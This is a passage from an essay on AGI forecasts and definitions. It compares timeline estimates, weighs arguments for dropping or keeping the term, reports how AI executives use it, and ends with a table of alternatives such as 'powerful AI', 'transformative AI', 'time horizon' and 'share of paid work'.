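The expert panel and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about the facts. The AI Futures Project's milestone is beating top experts, which is harder than the panel's threshold of beating the 90th percentile, so its date should be later if the two groups agreed about the facts. Its date is instead far earlier. It gives its milestone at least a 35 percent chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The panel also requires AGI to be on sale, fairly cheap and recognized by most panelists, but those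 conditions would probably add only a few years. Some experts may have changed their minds since May, given that new evidence led the AI Futures Project to bring its own dates forward.

The main evidence was METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. Their definition stayed the same, so their dates changed because their beliefs about AI changed. If they had forecast "AGI" without a fixed definition, readers couldn't tell whether the dates had changed for that reason or because the term's meaning had shifted.

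*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same definitions as the AI Futures Project but still disagrees with it, partly about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Tadepalli thinks it plausible that other fields would hold the AI back, for example because data is harder to collect there, and notes that METR's assessment has no evidence on this.

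The other part is about how much AI is already helping. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. By the same method, the headcount OpenAI's researchers said they would give up implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, and answers to hypothetical questions about headcount aren't very reliable either. But a controlled experiment could measure the speedup, and no definition of AGI would help with that.

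Forecasts also differ when the question is a simple measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR had already put one model at three hours and six minutes. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a model would reach eight hours about five months later, so all three forecasts were probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly every group had underestimated progress, with superforecasters among the worst. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's finding is a reason to move the experts' 2050 forecast earlier, though accurate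 forecasts of the next 18 months don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts may be a poor guide to who is right in the long run. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people surveyed about AI progress in 2025 also predicted when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task, with a median of 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected this by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the questions about 2025. People can therefore agree on next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when AI will reach that point. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people in the same organizations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

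### The case for dropping the term

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI would not suddenly transform the economy on reaching any particular level of ability, because companies and institutions take decades to adopt new technology. An announcement of AGI would therefore not help businesses plan or governments decide what to regulate. They contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, where a successful test left no doubt about what had changed.

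Their argument depends on AI being adopted gradually. The AI Futures Project would reply that AI able to do AI research could change a great deal within months of arriving. If so, at least one milestone matters, but "automated AI research" is a better name for it than "AGI".

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with how the term affects research. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same term assume that they want the same thing, and a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of funding and luck, without good reasons. They recommend setting more specific goals and letting more people help choose them. This is good advice for a research program, but an investor might object that the vague goal has helped attract a lot of investment.

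Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that one-sentence definitions can't work at all. "Human-level" fails because people differ so much and are themselves good mainly at the kinds of tasks they grew up with. "Able to solve any problem" fails because no program can solve certain problems, such as working out whether any given program will ever stop running. If the definition leaves those problems out, everything depends on which ones remain. Majumdar proposes scoring a system on a stated set of tasks with a stated budget. In simplified form:

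generality = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*

Here *s* is the system's score on each kind of task, and *w* is that kind's share of the total. Suppose a system scores 95 percent on coding and 40 percent on everything else. Its generality is 84 percent if coding makes up 80 percent of the tasks, and 51 percent if coding makes up 20 percent. Calling this system AGI has no clear meaning until someone states the shares, the budget and the pass mark.

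Majumdar also proves that no algorithm can correctly certify AGI in every case. That result matters less in practice, because people can still test a particular system on a large sample of tasks, as examiners test pilots without trying every possible flight.

The argument about the word may also never end. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called terms such as "art" and "democracy" essentially contested, because using them involves a value judgment as well as a description. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that "intelligence" is partly like this, and that rival definitions of AGI therefore describe different quantities rather than estimate the same one. More evidence about what AI can do would not settle which quantity matters. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. Even if it does, that isn't enough reason to drop the term, since people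 still find "democracy" useful.

### Do AI leaders still avoid the word?

Several executives criticized the term in 2025. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects their remarks. Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Dario Amodei said he had "always disliked" it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated". Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, described it as marketing "hypnosis". Microsoft's Satya Nadella didn't expect AGI soon "as defined, at least by us in our contract", and dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "benchmark hacking".

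Anthropic has mostly avoided the term "AGI", preferring phrases such as "country of geniuses" and "advanced AI". OpenAI has continued to use it, and Brockman announced the "AGI era" a little over a year after Altman's complaint. Nadella's forecast was about a contractual definition that has had no force since April, so it is weak evidence about AGI under any other definition. Benioff objected to hype, so he could use the term more modestly without contradicting himself.

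Gizmodo suspected that the leaders were backing away from the term because large language models can't reach AGI. A company might equally drop the term because its models had already met some definitions of it. Daniela Amodei seems to have meant something like this. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that she thinks some current models may have reached a kind of AGI. Avoiding the word is therefore poor evidence of how near AGI is.

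### The case for keeping it

The term AGI refers to one system that can take on a wide range of work, including work nobody prepared it for, and the usual substitutes leave out that idea. A thousand specialized products might do as much for the economy, but they would be a different kind of technology, and researchers who want to build the general kind need a name for it.

A rough threshold can also help with planning. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defense planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They use "AGI" to name the scenario, but they suggest that a government should revise its plans in response to measurable events, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

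The best reason to keep the term is that companies have made promises that depend on it. OpenAI's Charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. If companies drop the term just as AGI comes within reach, nobody will have to say whether such conditions have been met. Anyone who drops the term should therefore still be willing to check AI against their earlier definition.

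### What to say instead

**Powerful AI** is Dario Amodei's preferred term. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. This definition specifies the comparison group more clearly than "human-level" does, but there is still no test for whether a system meets it.

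**Transformative AI** suits economists and governments because it is usually defined by its effect on economic growth, but nobody can confirm that it has arrived until the growth appears in the statistics. The term's meaning has also begun to change. Fletcher and Khan describe a version from Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, that depends on an "Economic Turing Test". An AI passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. By his definition, transformative AI arrives when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. AI could meet that standard years before growth changed, so anyone who replaces "AGI" with "transformative AI" still needs to define the term.

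The term **automated researcher** is most useful to people who worry about AI improving itself and to labs that want this to happen. The AI Futures Project's definition depends on what a company would choose to give up. That is easier to ask about than intelligence, provided the company answers honestly.

**Time horizon** is the easiest to measure, but it has no clear endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to forecast automated coding from METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say it is unclear what finite task length, if any, would correspond to replacing human programmers. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate from that.

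**Share of paid work** is closest to what investors need to know, because it determines how much AI companies can sell. Anyone who uses it has to fix pay rates in advance, because pay for a job tends to fall when AI learns to do it. A share calculated at current pay could therefore stay low even as AI took over more of the work.

Even with these terms, people have to say which event they mean. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "timelines" may refer to the time until a system exists, until it affects the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

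| Term | What it measures | Who would find it useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Breadth and level of ability, in various senses | Researchers who want to build general systems; planners who need a scenario | No agreed definition |
| Powerful AI | Ability compared with top experts | People planning for very capable AI | No test |
| Transformative AI | Economic growth or, in Mann's version, jobs | Economists and governments | Visible only afterward, or ambiguous |
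| Automated researcher | Whether AI can replace people in AI research | AI labs and safety researchers | Depends on what labs disclose |
| Time horizon | Length of task at a stated success rate | Forecasters and software companies | Covers mostly software; no finishing line |
| Share of paid work | How much paid work AI can do | Investors, employers and labor ministries | Changes as pay and jobs change |
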